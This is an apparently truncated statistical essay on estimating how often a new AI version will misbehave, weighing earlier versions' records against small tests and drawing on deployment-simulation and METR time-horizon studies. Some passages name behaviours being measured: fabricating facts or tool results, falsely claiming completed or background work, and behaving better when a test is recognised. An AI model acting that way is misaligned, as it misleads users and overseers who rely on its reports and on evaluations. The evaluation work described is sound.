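# Earlier versions' record against new measurements in evaluating AI systems

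## The problem and the basic calculation

Companies that build AI systems replace them often, and before each release they want to know how the new system will behave in use, including how frequently it will invent facts, claim to have finished work that it never did, or help someone commit a crime. They can estimate this from the record of earlier versions and from tests of the new one. The record is usually large, because many people have used the earlier versions for months, but it describes systems that are being replaced. Tests measure the new system itself, but they are usually small because good tests cost money and the release date is close. An evaluator who has both kinds of evidence must decide how much to trust each.

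Suppose a developer has examined 20,000 answers from version A of its system and found an unwanted behaviour in 400 of them (2%). It then collects 100 answers from the next version, B, and finds the behaviour in 6 (6%). What rate should the developer expect once people are using B?

Answering 2% ignores the only evidence about B itself, while answering 6% sets aside 20,000 answers from a close relative because of six answers from B. If three of those six had turned out differently, the figure would have been 3%. Most people would settle somewhere between 2% and 6%. A short calculation, standard in Bayesian statistics, shows what each possible compromise assumes.

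### Version, rate, prior and measurement

A version is one release of an AI system together with everything that shapes its answers: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the tools the model can use, and its settings. The definition is broad because records seldom let anyone separate the effects of these parts. In *CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents in commercial use, the developers changed the harness (the software around the model) in the same periods in which they updated the model. *CARE* acknowledges that the trend across versions therefore cannot be attributed to the model alone. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats test results from different harnesses or reasoning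 settings as separate groups of evidence, even when the model name is the same. Under this definition, if the developer rewrites B's system prompt after the test, the 6 in 100 becomes part of the record of an earlier version.

The rate is the share of answers or runs in which a given behaviour occurs. It always depends on the set of prompts, which evaluators often describe vaguely. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US government's standards institute, NIST, separates a system's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and the error bars for the wider population are larger because they also account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. The same distinction applies to unwanted behaviour. If the testers wrote their 100 prompts to provoke B, then 6% is B's rate on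 prompts of that kind, and it may be a poor guide to B's rate among ordinary users. The running example assumes for now that the 100 prompts are a fair sample of ordinary use.

The prior is what the evaluator believes about B's rate before testing B, based here on A. The measurement is an estimate of B's rate from testing or observing B.

### How uncertain the two counts are

Both percentages have sampling error, which comes from looking at only some of the answers. The usual measure of its size is the standard error, which for a proportion p in n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is about 0.1 percentage points for A and 2.4 points for B. The textbook 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for B it runs from 1.3% to 10.7%.

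That textbook interval is doubtful with only 100 cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, generated 80,000 artificial test results with known true rates, each with between 3 and 100 cases, and counted how often various intervals contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The formula works worst near zero, where rates of unwanted behaviour tend to lie. If the behaviour never occurs in the test, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. If it occurs one to three times in 100, the lower end of the interval falls below zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older correction that works with small counts. For 6 in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. The choice matters here because A's 2% lies inside the textbook interval but outside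 Wilson's.

Small tests are common, so this matters in practice. According to the same paper, specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task, because each example needs expert labour. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost around $2 million.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose that B's 100 answers came from ten prompts with ten answers each, and that all six bad answers were replies to the same prompt. The standard correction for such clusters, which Bowyer and colleagues discuss, raises the standard error from 2.4 points to 5.7, so the 100 answers carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Even the corrected intervals were too narrow in their small simulated tests. Before entering n = 100 into any formula, an evaluator should check what the 100 counts, such as separate prompts or repeated answers to the same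 prompts.

### The Beta-binomial update

The calculation needs a way to write down a belief about an unknown rate θ between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(a − 1) · (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

and whose mean is a/(a + b). The two parameters mean little to most people as they stand, but a change of notation helps. Write m for the mean and k for the sum a + b, so that a = km and b = k(1 − m). The variance is then m(1 − m)/(k + 1), and a larger k makes a tighter belief.

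Now let the evaluator test n answers and find the behaviour in s of them. The probability of that result, for a given θ, is proportional to θ^s · (1 − θ)^(n − s). Bayes' rule tells the evaluator to multiply the prior by this probability. The exponents add, and the product is

θ^(km + s − 1) · (1 − θ)^(k(1 − m) + n − s − 1)

which is another Beta distribution, with parameters km + s and k(1 − m) + n − s. Its mean is the new estimate:

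**estimate = (k·m + s) / (k + n)**

The same expression can be rearranged as a weighted average of the prior mean and the measured rate:

estimate = [k/(k + n)] · m + [n/(k + n)] · (s/n)

The fraction k/(k + n) is the prior weight. The prior has exactly the same effect as k earlier answers from B, a share m of which showed the behaviour, which is why people describe a prior as "worth" k observations.

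Medical statisticians also use this language, under the name "effective sample size". *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* deals with very rare diseases, where trials are tiny and prior opinion matters a lot. It recommends showing experts the strength of their own opinion as an equivalent number of observations. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* specifies Beta priors by mean and effective sample size, so what somebody expects and how firmly they expect it are chosen separately. It uses three priors with means of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each worth two observations.

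For version B, with m = 2%, n = 100 and s = 6, different values of k give the following.

| Observations the prior is worth (k) | Prior weight | Estimate for B | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.00% | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 2% | 5.92% | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 50% | 4.00% | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 91% | 2.36% | 0.5 points |
| 20,000 | 99.5% | 2.02% | 0.1 points |

The top row ignores A. The row for k = 100 gives A's record and B's test equal weight, so the estimate falls halfway between 2% and 6%. The bottom row is full pooling, which counts every answer from A as if B had given it, so the estimate is 406 out of 20,100. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian framework for scoring language models, allows for this kind of calculation because an evaluator can carry earlier results into the prior. The method also extends to outcomes with more than two categories.

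The last column matters as much as the estimates. Under full pooling, the evaluator claims to know B's rate to within about 0.2 percentage points after looking at only 100 of B's answers. Nearly all of that precision comes from assuming that B's rate equals A's. A prior worth 20,000 observations implies, before any test of B, that B's rate is nearly certain to lie between 1.8% and 2.2%. A prior worth 100 observations has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a rate of 3% or 4% would not be very surprising.

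The number of answers on file from A therefore does not settle k. Those 20,000 answers are enough to set m very well, since they show that A's rate was close to 2%. But k has to express how far B has moved from A, and the obvious evidence for that is how much past versions changed from one to the next. If the developer examined another million answers from A, it would know A's rate to the third decimal place but would have learned nothing more about how much a new release changes.

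The value of k also determines how quickly new evidence outweighs the prior. Suppose the testers collect 10,000 answers from B and find the behaviour in 600, again 6%. With k = 100, the estimate rises to 5.96%. Full pooling still gives only 3.33%, and B would have to produce 20,000 answers before its own record had half the weight. Ergun and colleagues used a much weaker prior in a competition to predict whether AI systems would succeed on benchmark items. They based the prior on each system's results on other benchmarks, where they had enough of them, and fixed k at 2, so after 31 observed outcomes the prior kept only 6% of the weight. They also point out that an error in the prior mean shifts the estimate in proportion to the prior's weight. If A's true rate were 3% but the developer believed it was 2%, and B had given 100 answers, the error would shift B's estimate by 0.5 percentage points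 with k = 100 and by about 0.02 points with k = 2.

The prior weight depends only on k and n, so it stays the same however odd the measurement looks. If B had shown the behaviour in 30 of its 100 answers, a prior worth 100 observations would give an estimate of 16%. Hardly anyone would believe that figure. Either something in B has changed, in which case A's record is a poor guide, or something went wrong in the test. The averaging works when the prior and the measurement are roughly compatible, but the result doesn't show when they are not.

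There are also reasons to leave the record out. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so that the error bars reflect the benchmark results and not anyone's expectations about a particular model. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but the information it needs is typically unavailable or unreliable, and an arbitrary choice introduces bias. Their approach seems right for a published benchmark comparison, since readers want to see what the test found and can add their own expectations. But people deciding whether to release a model need the best available forecast, and 20,000 answers from the previous version are substantial evidence. The uniform prior also affects the estimate. In the notation above, it has m = 50% and k = 2, and it gives B an estimate of 6.9%, slightly further from A than the raw count.

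The calculation is easy, but it is hard to decide which past cases to use for m, how large to make k, and whether to take the count of 6 in 100 at face value.

### Sampling error and measurement bias

Everything so far has assumed that the 6 is correct, so the only uncertainty came from the small number of cases. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the standard error, and 10,000 answers from B would bring it down from 2.4 points to 0.24.

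Measurement bias does not shrink as the number of answers grows. Suppose that B's true rate is 2%, the same as A's, but the testers have switched to a new grader (the person or model that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour). The new grader catches every real case but also wrongly flags 4% of the harmless answers, so it flags 2% plus 4% of the remaining 98%, or about 5.9% in all. In a test of 100 answers, we would expect about six flags. In a test of 100,000 answers, the measured rate would still be about 5.9%, almost four points too high, even though the standard error would be less than a tenth of a point.

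The Beta-binomial update does not account for this bias. It weights the new evidence by its sample size, n, so a large biased test overrides the prior almost completely. With k = 100 and n = 100,000, the prior keeps about 0.1% of the weight, and nearly all of the test's bias carries over into the estimate. Ergun and colleagues say that their own method resists errors in the prior mean but does not protect against an unrepresentative sample. Bias can come from graders, from unrepresentative prompts, or from a system that recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

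A's record can also be biased. If the same faulty grader had judged both versions, it would have inflated both rates, and the comparison between them would have been less distorted than either rate. The false alarm in the example occurred because the grader changed between A and B.

### The deployment simulation study

The fullest public comparison of the two kinds of evidence on language models comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to measure a new version's behaviour before anyone outside the company has used it, and checks the resulting forecasts against what happened after release.

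The researchers draw user messages at random from real conversations with the version already in use. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including it, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest. The candidate model then writes the next answer. The share of these new answers that shows a given behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Since the prefixes are a random sample of what people recently asked, the forecast should apply to ordinary use, which is hard to claim for prompts that testers wrote or selected because they cause trouble. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, adds that the company has already used findings from the method in decisions about mitigations and releases.

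Each simulated conversation covers only one answer, so the user never reacts to the candidate, and the method can miss behaviour that develops over several exchanges. Deployment simulation measures the new version's rate, but the old version still influences the test because the prefixes include its answers and users wrote their messages to it.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, extremism, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine concern misaligned conduct and awareness of being tested. They include inventing tool results, falsely claiming to be working in the background, and presenting as fact something marked as untrue in the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI's reasoning model from August 2025, graded only the last answer in each conversation,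 using separate instructions for each category. For the misalignment categories, it could also read the candidate model's reasoning.

The data came from four releases in the GPT-5 series, all of them "Thinking" models, and amount to about 1.3 million conversations.

| Release | Dates of the sampled traffic | Conversations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
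| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

These are ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details automatically removed. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, API use, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Strictly, the rates describe only the conversations that remain. The paper gives them per 100,000 assistant turns (answers), so the 2% in the running example would be 2,000.

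After a release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new version's real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they used two weeks of traffic, starting a week after launch. They judged the forecasts in three ways: whether any important kind of misbehaviour had appeared that was not on their list, whether each known behaviour had become more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

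The researchers also compared the forecasts with baselines. The previous-rate baseline predicts that each behaviour will occur at the same rate as in the preceding version, so in the running example it predicts 2% for B. Another baseline, available for nine of the content categories, uses OpenAI's existing tests on prompts that had provoked bad answers before. Those tests give inflated rates by design, so the researchers fitted a line on logarithmic scales between past test scores and past rates in real use, and used it to convert the new scores into predicted rates.

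In terms of the Beta-binomial formula, the previous-rate baseline gives all the weight to the earlier version's rate, and deployment simulation gives it none. The study did not test a blend of the two forecasts. The only prior in deployment simulation is a technical one. The researchers convert a count K out of N into a rate with (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is the update with m = 50% and k = 1. This keeps a behaviour that never appeared in the sample from getting a forecast of exactly zero, and it changes little else with samples this large.

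The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so the researchers could have known the outcomes when they made them. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April. The model was already in use by the time they finished the revised set, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. The registration is especially valuable because the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise on the same data.

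The design also allows a partial check for bias. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could rerun the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations. If the simulated rate then differs from the real one by more than sampling error, the simulation is at fault, for instance because its web search tool does not work as it does in the real product. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently on its own prefixes than on those from GPT-5.2, the cause is the change in what people ask and in the conversations leading up to it. The check cannot detect grading errors, because the same grader judges the simulated and real answers. If it misgrades both in the same way, the forecast will match the outcome even though both are wrong.

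## Which past cases the prior should be built from

Like OpenAI's previous-rate baseline, the running example takes its prior mean from a single past version. An evaluator could instead average the last five versions, use only versions that introduced a new base model (the large network that a developer trains first and then adapts), or extend a trend. These choices give different prior means, and the Beta-binomial formula works with any of them.

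### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate a prior. In the 1860s, the logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing one. Anything has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and the same event can have a different frequency in each. Someone who wants to know how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live can consult the records of fifty-year-olds, of Englishmen or of people with tuberculosis, but can't tell from the records alone which to use.

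Version B raises the same difficulty. Suppose the developer's files show the behaviour in 2% of A's answers, in 3% of answers across its last five versions, and in 5% of answers from versions that came with a new base model. If B also has a new base model, all three figures come from systems that resemble it. With a prior worth 100 observations and a test result of 6 in 100, the estimate for B is 4%, 4.5% or 5.5%, respectively.

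Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probabilities as frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This rule works when one class contains the other. If the developer has good records for versions with new base models, it should prefer them to its records for versions in general. But narrower classes have fewer members, and the developer may have released only two such versions. Classes can also overlap without either containing the other. For example, B may have both a new base model and a new search tool. If past versions with a new base model averaged 5%, past versions with a new tool averaged 2%, and no past version had both, Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which average to use.

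In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects most other accounts of probability as well. Bayesians can avoid it by allowing any prior that obeys the rules of probability, but then their theory gives no guidance on what to believe about B before the test. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition, so "2% given A's record" and "5% given the record of new base models" can both be correct. He may well be right, but the developer still needs one figure for its release decision.

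### Exchangeability

In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief, worked out when past cases can serve as evidence about a new one. He called a series of cases exchangeable for a person who assigns the same probability to the results in any order. For example, ten answers are exchangeable for an evaluator who expects one of them to be bad but has no reason to expect it early or late, or on one prompt more than another.

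De Finetti proved that if a yes-or-no series is exchangeable however long it continues, the probability of any particular sequence of n results with s occurrences has the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θ^s · (1 − θ)^(n − s) dF(θ)

Someone would calculate this if they believed that every case had the same unknown rate θ and described their uncertainty about θ with the distribution F. F is the prior, and the Beta distribution is one convenient choice for it. So the Beta-binomial update requires the evaluator to regard the cases as exchangeable, which is a judgement about the evaluator's own knowledge.

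Full pooling treats all 20,100 answers from A and B as exchangeable. Few evaluators could honestly agree to that, since they know which answers came from the new version and suspect that new versions differ. A weaker assumption is more plausible: answers are exchangeable within each version, and the versions' rates are exchangeable with one another. Medical statisticians make the same move with whole trials. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, define exchangeability as the condition that the past studies and the current one are a random sample from a population of studies. Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho (2026), in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data*, write the usual model as

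θⱼ ~ N(μ, τ²)

where θⱼ is the true value in study j, μ is the average over all studies, and τ is the typical distance of a study from that average. For AI versions, θⱼ would be version j's rate, usually converted to log-odds because a rate cannot fall below zero. The evaluator estimates μ from past versions and uses it as the prior mean for the next one.

The assumption fails if the evaluator knows something that sets B apart, such as a new base model when no past version had one. Sometimes the evaluator can adjust for the difference. Hatswell and colleagues call studies conditionally exchangeable if they are a random sample only after adjustment for differences in patient characteristics. Suppose 16,000 of A's 20,000 answers came from ordinary questions, with 160 bad ones (1%), and 4,000 came from long tasks with tools, with 240 bad ones (6%). A's overall rate is then 2% (400 bad answers).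 If the developer expects half of B's answers to come from long tasks, the adjusted prior mean should be 3.5%, the rate B would have if it behaved exactly like A on each kind of work.

Evaluators can also use the new data to help decide which past cases belong in the prior. Ohigashi and colleagues describe the multisource exchangeability model, which lists every pattern of past sources that might be exchangeable with the current one and averages over the patterns, weighting each by how well it fits the data. With three earlier versions there are eight patterns. Suppose one earlier version had a rate of 2% and another 4%. B's 6 in 100 is about nine times as probable at 4% as at 2%, so the model would borrow mostly from the version with 4%. A faulty test also affects this choice. If the new grader flags too many answers, the model will give more weight to past versions whose high rates happen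 to match the grader's errors.

### Reference-class forecasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people planning a project usually forecast from its details, such as the steps involved, the people available and the obstacles they can foresee. Kahneman and Tversky called this the inside view and recommended also taking the outside view, which means looking at how similar projects turned out. Planners who use only the details tend to be too optimistic because they leave out the many delays that nobody can foresee.

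Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The whole distribution matters because a planner may want a budget with only a one-in-five chance of being too small. A developer could likewise record how the rate changed at each of its last ten releases and count how often it doubled. Its engineers might have convincing reasons to think B is safer than A, but they may have had equally convincing reasons before earlier releases that went badly.

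The main objection is that people can choose whichever class of past cases suits them. A product manager who wants to release B can cite A's 2%, while a colleague who wants to delay can cite the 5% for new base models. Both figures are real, but the choice between them still depends on opinion, which the procedure was meant to replace with a record.

One remedy is to choose the class of past cases before seeing the test results, as OpenAI's researchers registered their forecasts before they saw the real rates. This stops people from changing the class to explain away an unwelcome result, though their first choice can still be self-serving. Another is to repeat the calculation with every class that someone seriously proposes. If the candidate classes give estimates between 4% and 5.5%, the choice of class doesn't affect the decision when the release limit is 10%. The people deciding should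 know that it does when the limit is 5%.

Evaluators can also test the classes against past releases. They treat a past version's rate as unknown, predict it from each class, and keep the class whose predictions came closest. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that this kind of statistical comparison works when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot identify the right class for a single case. OpenAI's study covered 20 behaviours over three changes of version, which gives up to 60 predictions to score. These are weaker evidence than 60 independent predictions would be, because one change in training can move many of the rates together. A developer with one behaviour and three past versions would learn very little from this test.

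I would give the most credit to this last remedy where the data exist, and otherwise insist on the several calculations.

### Pocock's criteria for historical controls

Medical researchers have long argued about a similar choice. A trial compares patients on a new treatment with a control group on the standard one, and using patients from an earlier trial as controls saves time and money. But those earlier patients may be a poor guide even if they look similar. Testing Treatments' *Comparing patients given treatments today with apparently similar patients* (2015) reports comparisons in which similar patients received the same treatments at two points in time. The differences in death rates between the two points ranged from 24% better to 46% worse.

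In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed six conditions under which an old control group is acceptable. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) quotes them and works out what each means for hospital records. The conditions also apply fairly naturally to versions of an AI system.

| Pocock's condition for the old control group | Counterpart for AI versions |
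|---|---|
| It received the same precisely defined treatment | Same base model, training, system prompt, tools and settings |
| It came from a recent study with the same entry requirements | Recent versions, with the same rules for which conversations to include |
| The methods of evaluating treatment were the same | Same grader, grading instructions and definition of the behaviour |
| Important patient characteristics had a similar distribution | Similar users, languages, topics and conversation lengths |
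| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | Same developer, evaluation team and testing software |
| Nothing else suggests that results will differ | No training aimed at the behaviour, no new usage policy, no known fault |

One condition from clinical trials, that past and present cases receive identical treatment, fails at every release of an AI system. In a trial, the old patients stand in for people who are receiving the old treatment again, whereas an evaluator of AI uses the old system's record to predict how a new one will perform.

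According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, Pocock meant his conditions for a design that combines old controls with a new randomised control group. A developer can copy that design by rerunning A on B's 100 prompts, with B's grader. If A now shows the behaviour in about 6 of 100 answers, the most likely explanation is that the new test is harder, or its grader stricter, than the one that produced A's recorded 2%. This takes only another 100 answers and some grading, which is little work for what it can reveal.

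Evaluators cannot tell from a version's name whether the treatment stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes how providers change the weights, safety rules or servers behind a model without renaming it. The paper cites Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues also found more formatting mistakes in the June answers, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-4 had lost most of its programming ability. Chishti and colleagues also cite a 2025 case in which three bugs at Anthropic affected Claude Sonnet 4, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests. In their own small test, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change, but acknowledge that ordinary randomness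 in the answers can look the same from outside.

A record of 20,000 answers under one name may therefore cover several versions in the sense used here. A developer that logs the date and configuration with each answer can separate the versions later. Outside customers usually can't, because few providers disclose the details.

### Fatal and repairable differences

Hatswell and colleagues point out that old data seldom meet Pocock's conditions exactly. They suggest that researchers identify and measure the differences to see whether they can adjust for them or should discard the old data. For AI versions, whether adjustment is possible depends largely on what the developer has kept.

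A past case can't be used in the prior if its grader or definition has since changed and nobody can apply the new one to the old answers. Hatswell and colleagues note that medical definitions can change while their names stay the same, including what counts as a partial response to treatment. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* describes a related effect called stage migration. As diagnostic equipment improves, doctors find milder disease, and the average severity of patients assigned to a given stage falls. A more sensitive AI grader has much the same effect, because it counts borderline answers that the old grader passed. The rate rises, and the average counted answer becomes less serious.

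Doctors can rarely re-examine patients from an old trial, but a developer that stored A's answers can have the new grader judge a random sample of them. If the new grader flags 5% of the sample and the old grader flagged 2%, the prior mean for a test with the new grader should be 5%. Incomplete records are harder to correct. Harton and colleagues report that health records capture between 30% and 90% of deaths. If A's record consists of user complaints and users report only a third of bad answers, a true rate of 2% appears as about 0.7%. The developer can correct for this only if it knows what share of bad answers users fail to report.

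A developer can correct for differences in users if the two groups overlap and it knows enough about the conversations. The adjustment to 3.5% above used one characteristic, the kind of task, but Harton and colleagues' method can use many. They give each old patient a score e, the estimated probability that a patient with the same characteristics would be in the new trial. They then keep the old patients with the highest scores and weight each by e/(1 − e). An evaluator could get similar scores by training a simple classifier to tell A's conversations from those expected for B. An old conversation with a score of 0.5 would have a weight of 1 before rescaling, while one with a score of 0.2 would have a weight of 0.25. In nearly all the scenarios Harton and colleagues simulated, the method kept bias low and reduced variance compared with using the new trial alone.

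Researchers can also use matching, keeping only old patients who closely resemble new ones. *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) notes that matching gives nearly unbiased results when the model of similarity is correct, but discards patients without a match. Neither weighting nor matching helps when no old cases resemble the new ones. If B will handle telephone calls and A handled only text, no weighting of A's conversations will show how B behaves on the telephone. Hatswell and colleagues likewise conclude that when patient characteristics hardly overlap, there may be no statistical adjustment that can remove the bias.

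In one of their examples, the old data came from a promising source but lacked detail. A trial of the cancer drug cetuximab enrolled 329 patients in 11 centres but had no group on standard care. To supply one, other researchers went back to the three largest centres and found 66 patients who had received only standard care. Their publication did not describe the patients' characteristics, so readers could not check whether the groups were alike. It also reported survival but not tumour response, the trial's main outcome. A developer that saved the count of 400 in 20,000 but deleted the conversations would likewise be unable to reweight or regrade them.

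Changes in the system prompt or tools are easier to handle in AI than changes in care are in medicine, because a developer who still has A's weights can run A with B's system prompt and tools and use the result as the prior mean. This fails for behaviour that depends on something A lacked. For example, if A had no tools, it could not invent tool results, so its rate of zero can't be used to predict how often B will.

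When B has a new base model or a new round of training, the developer cannot simulate the effect by reweighting A's answers, and cannot give A the new training without turning it into B. The prior therefore has to be built from earlier changes of the same kind. If past changes of base model moved the rate a great deal, the prior should have little weight. If the new training is aimed at the behaviour itself, the developer has reason to expect the rate to fall, but may lower the prior mean only if similar training worked on earlier versions.

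Pocock's requirement that past data come from the same organisation seems the least serious one to break. Harton and colleagues say that hospital records fail it by definition, but consider them usable if the patients, treatment and measurements are similar enough. When a company releases its first AI product and has no record, another developer's models may help. Once the company has a few releases, its own will usually be a better basis for the prior, because another company's training and graders differ in ways outsiders cannot inspect.

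### Predecessor, average or trend

Suppose the evaluator has chosen four comparable versions from one developer, with rates of 3.5%, 3%, 2.5% and, for the latest version, A, 2%. Using only A, B's predecessor, gives a prior mean of 2%, while averaging all four gives 2.75%. A straight line fitted to the four rates predicts 1.5% for B. A line fitted to their logarithms, which can never predict a rate below zero, gives 1.7%.

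The best choice depends on how rates change from one release to the next. The table compares the average squared error of the three forecasts in three idealised situations, ignoring sampling error in the past rates. In the first, the exchangeable case, each version's rate varies independently around a fixed level with variance τ². In the second, each version's rate equals its predecessor's plus a random change with variance σ². In the third, the rate changes by exactly d at every release.

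| Prior mean from four versions | Scatter around a fixed level | Random change at each release | Steady change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 2.00 τ² | 1.00 σ² | d² |
| Average of four | 1.25 τ² | 1.88 σ² | 6.25 d² |
| Straight line through four | 2.50 τ² | 1.50 σ² | 0 |

The average of the earlier versions' rates does best when the versions are exchangeable, because averaging cancels much of their individual variation. It does worst when the rate moves steadily, because most of the versions it includes are out of date. A straight line through the earlier rates is exact when the rate changes steadily, but has large errors if the apparent trend was only scatter. The immediate predecessor's rate is never the worst of the three, so it is a sensible default when the evaluator has only a few versions and no clear idea how their rates change.

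AI capabilities have often improved steadily enough for a trend to be a serious candidate as the basis for the prior. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, publishes a well-known series of results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mainly software work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later.

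If the horizon doubles every D days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is 320 · 2^(73/D) minutes. METR's update gives three values of D, one for each of three starting years.

| Prior for Opus 4.6 | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 (121, 214 and 320 minutes) | 3.6 hours |
| No change from Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours |
| Doubling every 196.5 days, the trend since 2019 | 6.9 hours |
| Doubling every 130.8 days, the trend since 2023 | 7.9 hours |
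| Doubling every 88.6 days, the trend since 2024 | 9.4 hours |

METR reported 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. All five forecasts were too low, the average by the most and the recent trend by the least. The comparison isn't exact because METR corrected its method in March 2026. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. It is included in the Opus 4.6 result, but not in the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 or the doubling times. Correcting the Opus 4.5 figure as well would put the forecasts even further below the result.

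METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes). If Opus 4.5's true horizon was near the top of that interval, a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. Both measurements used the same tasks, so their errors are probably related, but this one case still cannot establish which trend was correct. The jump from 320 to 719 minutes implies a doubling time of 62 days, but that figure comes from two uncertain measurements and should not be treated as a new trend.

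The choice of starting year is another reference class problem. A longer series has more models, but the early ones may belong to a period of slower growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, notes that METR's original report had already suggested a faster pace from 2024, based on only six data points. It accepts the faster pace but predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a sizable share of computing budgets. Someone who finds that convincing has reason not to extend the 88.6-day trend for several years, even if it is the best guide to a release 73 days away.

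Trends also depend on how each point was measured. For its January update, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and retested 14 of its 33 models. Its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. Comparing the old figure for GPT-5 with the new one for Opus 4.5 gives a 2.3-fold increase in the horizon, while using the new tasks for both gives a 1.5-fold increase. METR could not retest every model, partly because some of the older ones were no longer available, so its trend since 2019 combines old measurements of the earliest models with new measurements of the rest.

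Even for one model, a trend in one quantity may not carry over to another. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's first announcement of that model's result. The 50% horizon had jumped, but the 80% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts 80% success, was 27 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. A forecast of no change did well for the 80% horizon. METR also wrote that it would be surprised if Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon above 20 hours, although METR's interval for that horizon extended that far at the time. METR had prior evidence that the interval did not include, from working with the model and seeing its results on other tests.

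Later results have not settled which trend to use. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound cannot show how fast the horizon is growing. METR also did not consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, because they depended on how METR treated cheating.

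The case for a trend is usually weaker for unwanted behaviour than for time horizons. Time horizons have grown over many releases as developers spent more on training, which gives a plausible reason to expect further growth. The rate at which a system invents facts may fall because developers train against it, then rise when they add a tool or reward longer answers. In the example with four versions, I would use A's 2% unless the developer could show that the same grader had measured all four and that whatever caused the decline also applied to B. The choice matters less than it may seem. With a prior worth 100 observations, the estimate for B is 3.75% using the straight line and 4.4% using the average. With a prior worth 1,000, the estimates are 1.9% and 3.0%.

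## How much versions differ sets the weight of the prior

Past cases determine the prior's mean, but the prior's weight depends on how far the new version's rate is likely to be from that mean.

### The break-even rule

Let d be the true change in the rate from A to B. The developer has measured the rate for each version, with sampling variance v0 for A and v1 for B.

Suppose the developer uses A's measured rate as its estimate for B. The error is then the true change plus the sampling error in A's rate. Sampling error averages zero, so the expected squared error is d² + v0. If the developer uses B's measured rate instead, the expected squared error is v1. A's rate alone is the better estimate when

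d² + v0 < v1

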